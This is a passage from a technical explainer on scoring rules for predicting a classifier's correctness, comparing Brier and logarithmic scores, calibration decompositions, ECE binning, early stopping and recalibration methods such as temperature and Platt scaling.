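When the classifier is wrong, the Brier gradient with respect to the assessor's logit z is largest where the assessor gave a two-thirds probability of being correct, and it shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches 1. A wrong answer that the assessor had given 0.999 therefore moves z about 1/125 as much as one it had given 0.5. Under the logarithmic score, the wrong answer given 0.999 moves z about twice as much as the one given 0.5.

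However, the Brier score shrinks the gradients from confident successes by the same factor. If 100 answers each get an output of 0.99 and 99 are right, the one failure contributes 0.99 to the logarithmic gradient and the successes contribute −0.01 each, so they cancel. Multiplying every term by 2q(1 − q) leaves the total at zero, so the Brier score has the same balance point. The two scores differ when fitting this group conflicts with fitting other groups that depend on the same parameters.

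Suppose an assessor outputs 0.999 for 1,000 easy answers, of which 990 are right, and 0.6 for 1,000 hard answers, of which 500 are right. Under the logarithmic score, the gradients sum to 9 for the easy answers and 100 for the hard ones. Under the Brier score, they sum to 0.018 and 48. If the two groups shared a parameter, the easy answers would have 9% as much influence on it as the hard ones under the logarithmic score, but only 0.04% as much under the Brier score.

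Confident mistakes can also dominate logarithmic training. In the easy group, the 10 failures contribute 9.99 to the gradient and the 990 successes contribute −0.99, so the failures make up 91% of the total absolute contribution. They are the main evidence that 0.999 is too high if they are real, but if they are marking errors, they pull the assessor away from the true success probability.

The logarithmic loss is convex in z, meaning that it curves upward everywhere. If z is a linear function of the features, any local minimum is therefore a global one. The Brier loss for a wrong answer stops curving upward once q passes two thirds. Buja and colleagues note that Newton's method, which uses this curvature to choose its steps, can then assign negative weights to some cases. An assessor that starts out confidently wrong can also learn slowly under the Brier score, because the gradients of the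 loss are then close to zero.

### Clipping

The logarithmic loss is infinite if the assessor gives probability 0 to something that happens, and a single such forecast makes the average loss infinite too. This can be a practical problem even for expert forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four sets of solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better average Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but their average logarithmic score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587.

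Clipping keeps the logarithmic loss finite by replacing any output beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Turtel and colleagues clipped to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which caps the loss at about 6.9. They did this partly so that even the worst valid forecast would do better than a response without a readable probability, which received a fixed penalty of 8. They note that clipping weakens the penalty for extreme overconfidence.

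Clipping at these limits removes the decision thresholds below 0.001 and above 0.999 from the sum. The clipped score is still proper, but no longer strictly proper. If the true success probability is 0.9999, outputs of 0.999, 0.9999 and 1 all have the same expected loss. A user who needs to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 therefore needs wider limits.

Clipping can also prevent a model from learning from its most confident errors. If the training software clips q before computing the loss, the gradient is zero beyond the limits, so an output of 0.9999 for a wrong answer is not corrected. Software can avoid this by computing the loss directly from z. For a wrong answer, the logarithmic loss is ln(1 + e^z), which is about 20 when z = 20. Computing q first in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round it to 1 and make the loss infinite. The direct formula avoids this rounding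 problem, but the penalty is still unbounded.

### When the assessor cannot fit every group

A small example shows how the weights change the fitted probabilities. In it, easy and hard cases are equally common, and the base classifier fails on 1% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. The assessor can tell them apart, but its form forces it to predict a failure rate of t for easy cases and 5t for hard ones, so it can choose only t.

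For the Brier score, the best t minimises (t − 0.01)² + (5t − 0.4)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 26t = 2.01, so t is about 0.0773. For the logarithmic score, the same step leads to 10t² − 6.45t + 0.41 = 0, and the relevant solution is about 0.0715.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 1% | 40% |
| Brier fit | 7.73% | 38.65% |
| Logarithmic fit | 7.15% | 35.74% |

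Neither fit is good for the easy cases, and more data would not help. The logarithmic score produces a closer fit than the Brier score on the easy cases and a less accurate one on the hard cases, because its weight at the fitted values is about 3.5 times as large for the easy cases as for the hard ones.

Which fit is better depends on the user's cutoff. Someone who accepts answers with a failure rate below 10% makes the right decision with either fit. With a cutoff of 7.5%, the user correctly accepts the easy cases only when using the logarithmic fit, and with a cutoff of 37%, the user correctly sends the hard cases to review only when using the Brier fit.

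Buja and colleagues conclude that when a model cannot fit the true probabilities, fitting it separately for each threshold can do at least as well as using a single fit for all thresholds. They warn that the logarithmic score's emphasis on probabilities near 0 and 1 can lead to poor decisions at both extremes. They expect tailoring the fit to a threshold to help linear models more than flexible ones. In this example, an assessor that can set the two failure rates separately would learn 1% and 40% under either score, given enough data. With less data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, proper rules can still favour different fits, because each has its own regularising effect.

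### The argument over which score is better

One argument for the logarithmic score is based on likelihood ratios. If outcomes are independent, the difference between two assessors' total logarithmic losses is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observed labels were under one assessor's outputs than under the other's. A difference of 3 corresponds to a ratio of about 20. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, writes that no other scoring rule is consistent with using these ratios to update the weights given to competing forecasters.

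Logarithmic regret therefore measures how quickly evidence accumulates against a wrong probability. If the true probability is 0.99 and an assessor states 0.999, the expected evidence against the stated value reaches a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 after about 213 cases. If the true probability is 0.5 and the assessor states 0.509, the Brier regret is the same, but reaching that ratio takes about 18,500 cases. A defender of the Brier score can answer that easily detected errors are not always harmful. For example, a user with a decision threshold of 0.9 would make the same decision with either of these stated probabilities as with the true one.

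When the assessor's form is correct, maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to training on the logarithmic score, makes the best use of a large sample. An outcome with success probability q has variance q(1 − q), so outcomes are less noisy when q is near 0 or 1. The logarithmic score weights errors by the inverse of this variance, while the Brier score weights them as if all outcomes were equally noisy.

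The gain can be large. Suppose an assessor has the correct gap of 39 percentage points between the hard and easy failure rates built in, and only has to estimate the overall level. The true rates are again 1% and 40%, with 1,000 cases of each kind. The Brier fit gives both groups equal weight, and its estimate of the easy failure rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The logarithmic fit gives the easy group about 24 times as much weight, which reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points. The Brier fit would need about 6.6 times as much data to match that precision.

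Buja and colleagues reply that this concern with variance can be misguided, because the main problem with individual yes-or-no outcomes is usually bias from a model of the wrong form. Their objection fits the earlier example, where the assessor had to output t and 5t. More data could not bring its estimate for the easy cases down to 1% without ruining its estimate for the hard ones. The efficiency argument is strongest when the assessor's form is right but data are scarce.

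Locality, a third property of the logarithmic score, matters less here. A local score depends only on the probability given to what happened. Bickel credits Shuford and colleagues with proving that the logarithmic score is the only proper rule with this property when there are more than two possible outcomes. On an exam question with four possible answers, for example, a student can give the correct answer a higher probability than a classmate does and still get a worse Brier score, because that score also depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong answers. An assessor predicts only two outcomes, right and wrong, so stating q fixes the other probability at 1 − q. Every score is then local, and all three standard scores rank stated probabilities identically on any single case. Their averages over many cases can still produce different rankings, as they did for the solar flare forecasts.

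The main practical argument for the Brier score is that its loss never exceeds 1. When an answer given a 0.9999 probability of being correct is wrong, the logarithmic loss is 9.2, as much as the total expected loss from about 14 answers whose success probability of 0.6 was predicted exactly. The Brier loss equals that of only about four such answers. This upper limit reduces the influence of marking errors, which can make an answer that was almost certainly right look like a confident mistake.

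The Brier score protects only partly against marking errors, because these errors shift the minimum of both scores by the same amount. It only reduces how much the wrong labels affect parameters shared with other cases, and it gives the same small weight to real failures. Clipping the predicted probabilities also bounds the logarithmic score, but removes distinctions between probabilities beyond the limits.

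The economist Reinhard Selten (1998, quoted in Dimitriadis et al.) objected that the logarithmic score implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", a value judgment he considered unacceptable. He also rejected the idea that giving a very improbable event a probability of zero is unforgivable if the event then happens.

Selten justified the Brier score with axioms, including one he called neutrality. It requires the regret from stating q when the true probability is p to equal the regret from stating p when the true probability is q. The Brier regret, (q − p)², is symmetric in this way. The logarithmic regret violates neutrality, since stating 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99 gives a regret of 0.0141, while stating 0.99 when it is 0.999 gives 0.0067. According to Bickel, Selten proved that the quadratic score, the general form of the Brier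 score, is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, and Savage had already shown this for two outcomes.

Whether a score should penalize overstatement and understatement equally depends on the decisions that follow. Suppose a wrong answer costs 200 times as much as a review, so the user should accept answers only when the probability of correctness is above 0.995. If the true probability is 0.99 and the assessor states 0.999, the user accepts the answer at an expected cost of 2 reviews, when reviewing it would have cost 1. If the true probability is 0.999 and the assessor states 0.99, the user pays for a review, when accepting would have cost only 0.2 reviews on average. The first error therefore loses the user 1 review and the second loses 0.8. The losses would be equal at a threshold halfway between the two probabilities, and the Brier score makes them equal overall by weighting all thresholds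 equally.

Another argument about distance was over whether a scoring rule should always favour stated probabilities closer to the truth. Bickel reports that Daniel Friedman proposed this requirement, proved that the quadratic and spherical scores meet it for some measure of distance, and conjectured that the logarithmic score meets it for none. Robert Nau replied that the requirement only adds a form of transitivity that is hard to justify. For an assessor, every strictly proper rule meets part of the requirement, because Buja and colleagues show that the expected loss always rises as the stated probability moves away from the truth in either direction. Rules can therefore rank two stated probabilities differently only when one is an overestimate and the other an underestimate.

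Dimitriadis and colleagues see no apparent reason to prefer one strictly proper rule over all others. To compare finished forecasts, they suggest plotting the average decision loss at every threshold. A forecast with the lower loss at every threshold is better under every proper score. In their solar flare data, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts had a lower loss than the Korean ones at every threshold. Training an assessor still requires choosing a weight function in advance. A user with a known threshold near 0.9 has reason to use a tailored rule. A user who must distinguish failure rates of 1% and 0.1% has reason to use the logarithmic score, if the labels are reliable enough to show such a difference.

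## How a score combines calibration and sharpness

Two assessors can have the same average loss for different reasons. One may give probabilities that do not match the observed success rates, while the other gives probabilities that match but hardly vary from case to case. A proper score combines both faults in one number, which can be decomposed algebraically to measure each separately.

Suppose a base classifier is right on 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. The two kinds are equally common, so it is right on 80% overall. Three assessors predict its correctness:

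| Assessor | Output, easy | Output, hard | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.1375 | 0.423 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.158 | 0.484 |

B outputs the true success rates and has the lowest loss under both scores. C separates the same cases as B, but its Brier score is barely better than that of A, which gives every case the same probability.

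### Four properties

A is calibrated because the classifier is right on 80% of the cases given 0.80. B is also calibrated. C is not, because the classifier is right on only 95% of the cases given 0.99 and on 65% of those given 0.45.

Sharpness is how far the stated probabilities spread toward 0 and 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) treats it as a property of the forecasts alone, so measuring it requires no outcomes. One measure is the average of q(1 − q), where q is the stated probability and lower values mean sharper forecasts. This average is 0.160 for A, 0.1375 for B and 0.129 for C, so C is the sharpest.

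Resolution is how much the observed success rate differs between groups of cases given different probabilities. It doesn't depend on what those probabilities are. A has no resolution because it puts all cases in one group. B and C have the same resolution because each divides the cases into a group with a 95% success rate and a group with a 65% success rate.

Discrimination is how well the outputs rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. AUROC is 0.5 for A, no better than chance, and 0.73 for B and C. Unlike resolution, AUROC depends on whether the higher outputs go to right answers or wrong ones. An assessor that swapped B's outputs, giving 0.65 to easy cases and 0.95 to hard ones, would have the same resolution as B but an AUROC of 0.27. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that outputs 0 for every positive case and 1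 for every negative one. Its resolution is the highest possible, though all its predictions are wrong.

The names vary between fields. Meteorologists usually call calibration "reliability", and some authors use "sharpness" for what is here called resolution.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard decomposition in 1973. It starts by grouping cases that have the same stated probability. For group k, let qₖ be that probability, pₖ the share of cases the base classifier gets right, and sₖ the group's share of all cases. Let p̄ be the overall success rate. The split of the Brier loss into entropy and regret applies within each group:

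average loss in group k = pₖ(1 − pₖ) + (qₖ − pₖ)²

Averaging over the groups gives

Σ sₖ(qₖ − pₖ)² + Σ sₖpₖ(1 − pₖ).

The second sum equals p̄ − Σ sₖpₖ². An average of squares is the square of the average plus the variance, so Σ sₖpₖ² = p̄² + Σ sₖ(pₖ − p̄)². Substituting this gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = Σ sₖ(qₖ − pₖ)² − Σ sₖ(pₖ − p̄)² + p̄(1 − p̄)

The three terms are miscalibration, resolution (which is subtracted) and base-rate uncertainty. For C, miscalibration is half of 0.04² plus half of 0.20², or 0.0208. Resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225, and uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total is 0.1583. Miscalibration cancels 92% of the benefit of C's resolution, and nearly all of the miscalibration comes from the hard cases.

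The uncertainty term is the same for every assessor of a given base classifier on the same cases, but it differs between base classifiers. For a classifier that is right 99% of the time, it is 0.0099, so an assessor that always outputs 0.99 has a far lower Brier score than B without distinguishing between cases. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) suggests dividing resolution by uncertainty, which gives a share between 0 and 1, like the R² of a regression. For B the share is 14%, so most of the uncertainty about whether the classifier is right remains even after B has correctly separated easy cases from hard ones.

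### The version for any proper score

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, replaces Murphy's lengthy derivation with differences between the average scores of three forecasts. The first is the original forecast, the second is a recalibrated version that replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed for it, and the third is the constant base rate. For C, the recalibrated version is B and the constant forecast is A:

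- Miscalibration: score of C − score of B
- Resolution: score of A − score of B
- Uncertainty: score of A

These differences add up to C's score whatever the scoring rule. Under a strictly proper rule they also have the right meaning, as Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed for any finite number of outcomes. Let H be the rule's entropy and d(q, p) the regret from stating q when the true probability is p. The average loss in group k is H(pₖ) + d(qₖ, pₖ). Stating p̄ for every group would give an average loss of H(p̄), which must also equal Σ sₖ[H(pₖ) + d(p̄, pₖ)]. Solving for Σ sₖH(pₖ) and substituting gives

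average score = Σ sₖd(qₖ, pₖ) − Σ sₖd(p̄, pₖ) + H(p̄).

Regret is zero only when the two probabilities are equal, so the miscalibration term is zero only for a calibrated assessor, and the resolution term is zero only when every group has the same success rate. In 1982, before Bröcker's work, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg published a similar result for two outcomes, the case that matters for assessors.

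For the logarithmic score, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and resolution is the mutual information between the assessor's output and the correctness label. The table shows both decompositions.

| Assessor | Brier miscalibration | Brier resolution | Logarithmic miscalibration | Logarithmic resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0774 |
| C | 0.0208 | 0.0225 | 0.0611 | 0.0774 |

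The uncertainty is 0.16 for the Brier score and 0.500 for the logarithmic score. C's miscalibration cancels 92% of the benefit of its resolution under the Brier score and 79% under the logarithmic score.

### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed that forecasters make their forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. They studied forecasts of continuous quantities such as wind speed, where a common test checks whether outcomes fall evenly across the forecast distributions. In their simulation of 10,000 forecasts, four forecasters passed this test, although only one used the true distributions and another issued the same forecast every time.

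They conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to forecasting the true distribution, and deliberately did not specify which kind of calibration. According to Pohle, Tsyplakov proved a version of the principle in 2011 by requiring outcomes to match the forecast among all cases given that forecast. This is the definition of calibration used for assessors.

Murphy's derivation shows why the principle works for the Brier score. If qₖ = pₖ in every group, the average loss is Σ sₖqₖ(1 − qₖ), which is also the measure of sharpness. The sharper of two calibrated assessors therefore has the lower loss, as in the comparison of A and B.

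This link holds only with calibration. C's sharpness of 0.129 would equal its Brier score if its probabilities were accurate, but its actual score is 0.158. An assessor that always outputs 1 is as sharp as possible but has no resolution. Its Brier score is 0.2, worse than A's, and its logarithmic score is infinite. The decomposition has no term for sharpness, so more extreme outputs lower the loss only if they bring the probabilities closer to the success rates or separate cases with different rates.

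Sharpness is still useful in practice because we can compute it before we know any outcomes. If B remains calibrated on a new batch of cases, the average of q(1 − q) over that batch predicts B's Brier score on it.

### When calibration and resolution trade off

An ideal assessor has zero miscalibration and the highest resolution its inputs allow, because it outputs the success probability of every case given those inputs. Correcting a miscalibrated assessor need not reduce its resolution. For example, changing C's 0.99 to 0.95 and its 0.45 to 0.65 turns it into B. Zhu and Ebert point out that this kind of statistical correction can improve calibration but not resolution. A is already calibrated, so it can improve only with a feature that helps separate easy cases from hard ones.

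The conflict arises when an assessor can't use its information perfectly. Pohle gives an example in which forecasters predict the sum of two independent standard normal variables. A forecaster who always states the mean, 0, has an average squared error of 2. Another forecaster sees the first variable with added noise of variance v and states that reading as the forecast. The reading adds 1/(1 + v) of resolution and v²/(1 + v) of miscalibration, so the average squared error is 1 + v, and using the reading helps only if v is below 1. Dividing the reading by 1 + v would remove the miscalibration and make the reading useful at any noise level, but the forecaster would need to know v.

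A similar choice arises when an assessor has few training labels. Suppose a feature divides the cases into two equal groups with success rates of 0.82 and 0.78. Using the feature adds 0.0004 to the Brier resolution but leaves half as many labels for estimating each rate. With N labels in total, the extra sampling error raises the expected Brier loss by about 0.16/N, so ignoring the feature gives a lower expected loss when N is below about 400.

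The scoring rule determines how much miscalibration is worth accepting for a given gain in resolution. Two more assessors, D and E, have the same resolution as B, but each is miscalibrated on one kind of case. D puts the failure rate of easy cases at 1 in 10,000 when it is 1 in 20, and E overstates the failure rate of hard cases.

| Assessor | Output, easy | Output, hard | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
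|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9999 | 0.65 | 0.139 | 0.554 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.162 | 0.472 |

The Brier score ranks D above E, but the logarithmic score reverses the order. D's miscalibration cancels 6% of the benefit of its resolution under the Brier score, but its penalty under the logarithmic score is 1.7 times the benefit. For E, the penalty is 108% of the benefit under the Brier score and 63% under the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so more test data would not settle the disagreement.

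The solar flare forecasts show the same effect. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the Dublin forecasts had more resolution than the Korean ones under the Brier score (0.052 against 0.035), but the Dublin forecasts had a worse Brier score because they were also more miscalibrated (0.034 against 0.007). Under the logarithmic score, the miscalibration of the Korean forecasts was infinite, although their reliability curve was close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration.

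Both scores average over users with different decision thresholds, so the trade-off either score makes between calibration and sharpness may not suit a particular user. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) shows that the decomposition also applies to Murphy curves, which plot the average decision loss at each threshold. A user with a threshold of 0.9 makes the same decisions with C as with B, accepting easy answers and sending hard ones to review, so C's miscalibration does not harm this user. A user with a threshold of 0.6 should accept every answer and would do so with A, but would send the hard ones to review with C, which gives them 0.45. C leads to better decisions than A for thresholds between 0.65 and 0.95, and to worse ones between 0.45 and 0.65 and between 0.95 and 0.99.

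### Errors hidden within groups

A is perfectly calibrated, yet the probability it states is 15 percentage points too low for every easy case and 15 points too high for every hard one. The errors cancel because calibration compares each stated probability only with the average success rate of the cases that received it.

The same can happen with a better assessor. Suppose half the easy cases are history questions, which the base classifier gets right 99% of the time, and half are law questions, which it gets right 91% of the time. B outputs 0.95 for both and is still calibrated. A user who accepts answers scored above 0.93 would accept the law answers, although sending them to review would be better.

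Pohle distinguishes two standards for forecasts. A forecast is ideal relative to a set of information if it equals the true probability given all that information. It is autocalibrated if it equals the true probability given only the forecast itself. The first standard implies the second, but not the reverse. If the subject of each question is among B's inputs, B meets only the second.

The decomposition counts this error as missing resolution, not miscalibration. If B output 0.99 for history and 0.91 for law, its Brier resolution would rise by 0.0008 and its logarithmic resolution by 0.0096. You can't see this possible gain from B's score alone. Finding the error requires checking calibration separately for each subject. This is possible only if the data include each case's subject, and each further division leaves fewer cases per group.

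Comparing the average output with the overall success rate is a still weaker check. An assessor that outputs 0.99 for easy cases and 0.61 for hard ones passes because its average output, 0.80, matches the overall success rate, even though both of its probabilities are wrong.

### What binning does to ECE

Most assessors produce many outputs, often a different one for every case, so the success rate for an exact output can't be measured directly. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore groups outputs into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. It takes the absolute gap between the average output and the observed success rate in each bin, then averages these gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin. With C's two outputs in separate bins, each bin holds half the cases and the gaps are 0.04 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.12.

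ECE does not measure resolution. It is 0 for both A and B, so selecting by ECE alone does not favor the assessor that separates easy cases from hard ones. ECE can also miss miscalibration, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose an assessor outputs 0.81 for cases with a success rate of 0.89, and 0.89 for equally common cases with a success rate of 0.81. If one bin covers 0.8 to 0.9, the ECE is 0, even though the assessor ranks the two groups backwards. With bins half as wide, the ECE is 0.08.

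Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but contain fewer cases, so chance has more effect. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assessor gives outputs close to 0.8 on 1,000 test cases. Chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03 with ten equal-sized bins and about 0.10 with 100 bins, which is nearly as much as C's real miscalibration.

Binning affects the Brier decomposition too. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, studied 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. The miscalibration term was zero with one bin and rose as they added bins. With few bins, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the actual Brier score. Siegert explains that binning replaces each forecast with the average of its bin, so the three terms add up to the score of the averaged forecasts, not the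 original ones. Stephenson and colleagues add two terms for the variation within bins, which make the sum equal the Brier score.

Small groups also inflate the estimates of miscalibration and resolution. When ten cases share a success probability of 0.8, their observed success rate differs from 0.8 by chance, which adds 0.016 on average to the estimated Brier miscalibration. It adds about as much to the estimated resolution, so the errors nearly cancel in the total score. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that a sample decomposition therefore overstates how much recalibration could improve the score.

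Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a 2022 review by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, who warn that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results". As an alternative to ECE, Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend the Brier miscalibration term, computed with isotonic regression. This method sets the bins automatically and finds the success rates that best fit the outcomes, provided that the rates never decrease as the output rises. The resulting terms are never negative and always combine to give the score. Because the fitted rates can't decrease, the assessor that swaps B's outputs gets a single rate of 0.80 for all cases. Its resolution term is therefore zero, so this version of the term measures only discrimination in the right direction.

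Isotonic regression leaves some uncertainty in the estimate of miscalibration. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) used it to recalibrate two insurance pricing models, then estimated their miscalibration with two versions of Murphy's decomposition. For each model, the second version's estimate was nearly three times the first's; the first seemed too low and the second too high. But both versions gave the same model the higher resolution, by almost the same margin.

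## How training and recalibration change calibration and sharpness

An assessor's calibration and its resolution change at different rates during training. The version that best separates right answers from wrong ones often does not give the most accurate probabilities.

### Overconfidence from prolonged training

A flexible assessor, such as a large neural network, can learn to predict a probability on the correct side of 0.5 for every training case. From then on, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the logarithmic loss on every training case. The training loss then has no minimum, so training keeps making the assessor more confident.

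New cases are not so cleanly separated. Suppose the assessor outputs 0.9 for a type of question that the base classifier always got right in the training data but gets right only 90% of the time in general. Doubling the logits raises the output to 0.988. The training loss on these questions falls from 0.105 to 0.012, while the expected loss on new ones rises from 0.325 to 0.452. Doubling the logits doesn't change the ranking of cases, so it harms only calibration.

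Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed this in image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, its logarithmic loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Its final ECE was 12.7%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer network of an older design. Calibration also worsened as they made networks deeper or wider, though they did not claim to have shown the cause.

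Later work found exceptions to the contrast between old and new networks. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) cites 2019 experiments by Johansson and Gabrielsson in which small networks of the older kind were also often poorly calibrated. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which newer networks were well calibrated after a single pass through a very large dataset. Fine-tuning, which usually repeats a smaller dataset several times, often undid this. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that with enough data, lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the loss on new cases. This reasoning does not apply to an assessor that goes through a few thousand correctness labels many times.

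### Choosing when to stop

The usual safeguard is early stopping. After each epoch (a pass through the training data), the developer computes the loss on a separate validation set, then keeps the version with the lowest loss. Berta and colleagues show that early stopping can select the wrong version. They split the loss into calibration error and refinement error (uncertainty minus resolution) and find that the two are lowest at different epochs.

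The table shows how this could happen to an assessor for the previous section's base classifier, which is right on 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. The assessor's early version is calibrated but puts one in six cases in the wrong group. The late version separates the groups perfectly, but its logits are twice as large as they should be.

| Version | Outputs | Actual success rates | Logarithmic loss | Loss after recalibration |
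|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Late | 0.997 and 0.775 | 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.493 | 0.423 |

Early stopping on the validation loss keeps the early version, but halving the logits of the late version would have given a better assessor than either version.

Berta and colleagues prove that refinement error equals the lowest expected loss that any function of the model's outputs could achieve. They estimate this error after every epoch by fitting a simple recalibration to the validation set. They keep the model from the epoch with the lowest loss after recalibration, then recalibrate it for use. For neural networks they recommend temperature scaling, because its single parameter is unlikely to overfit the validation set.

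The method was tested on two image networks, each trained ten times on each of three datasets. The comparison versions, chosen by ordinary early stopping, were also recalibrated, so any gain came from the choice of epoch. On CIFAR-100, the new method lowered the test loss from 1.015 to 0.983 for one network and from 0.798 to 0.771 for the other, with almost no change in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the first network's loss from 0.161 to 0.154 and raised its accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%. On photographs of house numbers, it made almost no difference.

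Using the ordinary Brier score to decide when to stop training matched the new method for that network on CIFAR-10 but gave little improvement on CIFAR-100. Berta and colleagues suggest it as an alternative that needs less computation, because the Brier score reacts less than the logarithmic score to sudden changes in calibration error.

Assessors often work with tables of features, so the results on 196 tabular datasets may be a better guide. The method helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but the results on smaller ones were noisy. A dataset with 10,000 rows had 1,600 validation cases. If a base classifier failed on 1% of them, the assessor's developer would choose the epoch based on about 16 failures.

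### When minimising the loss produces calibration

The late version in the table is miscalibrated, so some function of its outputs has a lower loss, by Błasiok and colleagues' result on perfect calibration. Their result on approximate calibration considers only smooth adjustments, in which the correction η(q) added to an output q changes no faster than q does.

Let G be the largest reduction in the expected Brier score that any such adjustment could achieve. Let S be the smooth calibration error, the largest average value of (y − q)η(q) over all functions η that obey the same limit and stay between −1 and 1. Then

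S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

If an assessor always outputs 0.9 when the success rate is 0.8, its smooth calibration error S is 0.1. The best adjustment subtracts 0.1 from every output and lowers the Brier score by 0.01, which is S². The first inequality is the useful one for training because it implies that S is at most 0.01 if no smooth adjustment could lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001.

For the logarithmic score, the adjustments apply to the logits instead and shift them by at most 4. If G and S now stand for the corresponding quantities on the logit scale, then 2S² ≤ G ≤ 4S. Halving the logits of the late version is such an adjustment because it shifts them by less than 3.

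Training can reach this condition only if the model can make the adjustments itself. A neural network can do so with a few extra layers, but logistic regression can't because the shape of its output curve is fixed. Błasiok and colleagues also prove a bound for training that minimises the Brier score plus a complexity penalty. If the model family includes all the smooth adjustments and each would add at most λ to the penalty, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. They think ordinary training of deep networks may have a similar effect, but call this speculative.

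These results concern the expected loss on the whole population, so they give no guarantee for an assessor that has memorised its training labels.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration keeps the assessor's parameters fixed and uses held-out data to fit a function that converts the assessor's outputs into better probabilities.

Temperature scaling divides every logit z by a number T, chosen to minimise the logarithmic loss on the held-out cases. The new output is σ(z/T), where σ is the sigmoid function. Outputs move toward 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, adjusting this single parameter reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 12.7% to 1.0%.

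Temperature scaling cannot change an output of 0.5, so if the base classifier is right on 65% of the cases given 0.5, no value of T will correct the error. Berta and colleagues note that an added intercept is needed when classes are imbalanced. Correctness labels are usually imbalanced because most base classifiers are right more often than wrong.

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced for support vector machines in 1999, outputs σ(az + b), where a and the intercept b are chosen to minimise the logarithmic loss on a held-out set. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so the recalibrated outputs and the correctness labels have the same average on that set.

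Some software applies the same formula to the probabilities instead of the logits. Silva Filho and colleagues show that the resulting S-shaped curve can correct underconfidence but fits overconfidence badly and distorts probabilities that are already calibrated. They recommend beta calibration, which sets the new logit to a ln q − b ln(1 − q) + c. This formula can adjust probabilities near 0 and near 1 by different amounts. It is the same as Platt scaling on logits when a = b, and it leaves the outputs unchanged when a = b = 1 and c = 0.

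Isotonic regression, which set the bins in the previous section, can also recalibrate an assessor. It sorts the held-out cases by output and merges neighbouring groups wherever the group with the higher output has the lower success rate. Suppose four equal groups, in order of output, have success rates of 0.60, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.95. The method merges the middle two, and the recalibrated outputs are 0.60, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.95. It can fit any rising curve, but it estimates each step only from the cases in that step.

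### Recalibrating when failures are rare

For an accurate base classifier, the number of failures in the held-out set matters more than the number of cases. At a failure rate of 1%, 1,000 cases contain about ten failures. Even if Platt scaling had to estimate only b, its standard error would be about 1/√10, or 0.32 on the logit scale. A true failure rate of 1% could then easily be estimated as anything from 0.5% to 1.9%. Getting within about 20% of the true rate would take around 100 failures, or about 10,000 cases.

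Isotonic regression needs even more data because it needs failures in every part of the range. If the base classifier was right on all 300 held-out cases with the highest outputs, the method assigns them a probability of 1. But a group with a true failure rate of 1% would produce 300 right answers in a row about 5% of the time. The first failure in this group after deployment would make the average logarithmic loss infinite.

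Berta and colleagues avoid infinite losses by mixing the recalibrated probabilities with a small share of 50:50 probabilities. With N held-out cases, the share is 1/(N + 1), so for N = 1,000 the highest possible output is 0.9995. However, that output still implies a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, based on only 300 cases.

### Why recalibration cannot add resolution

AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs, and a strictly increasing function preserves that order. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, as is Platt scaling when a is positive, so neither changes AUROC.

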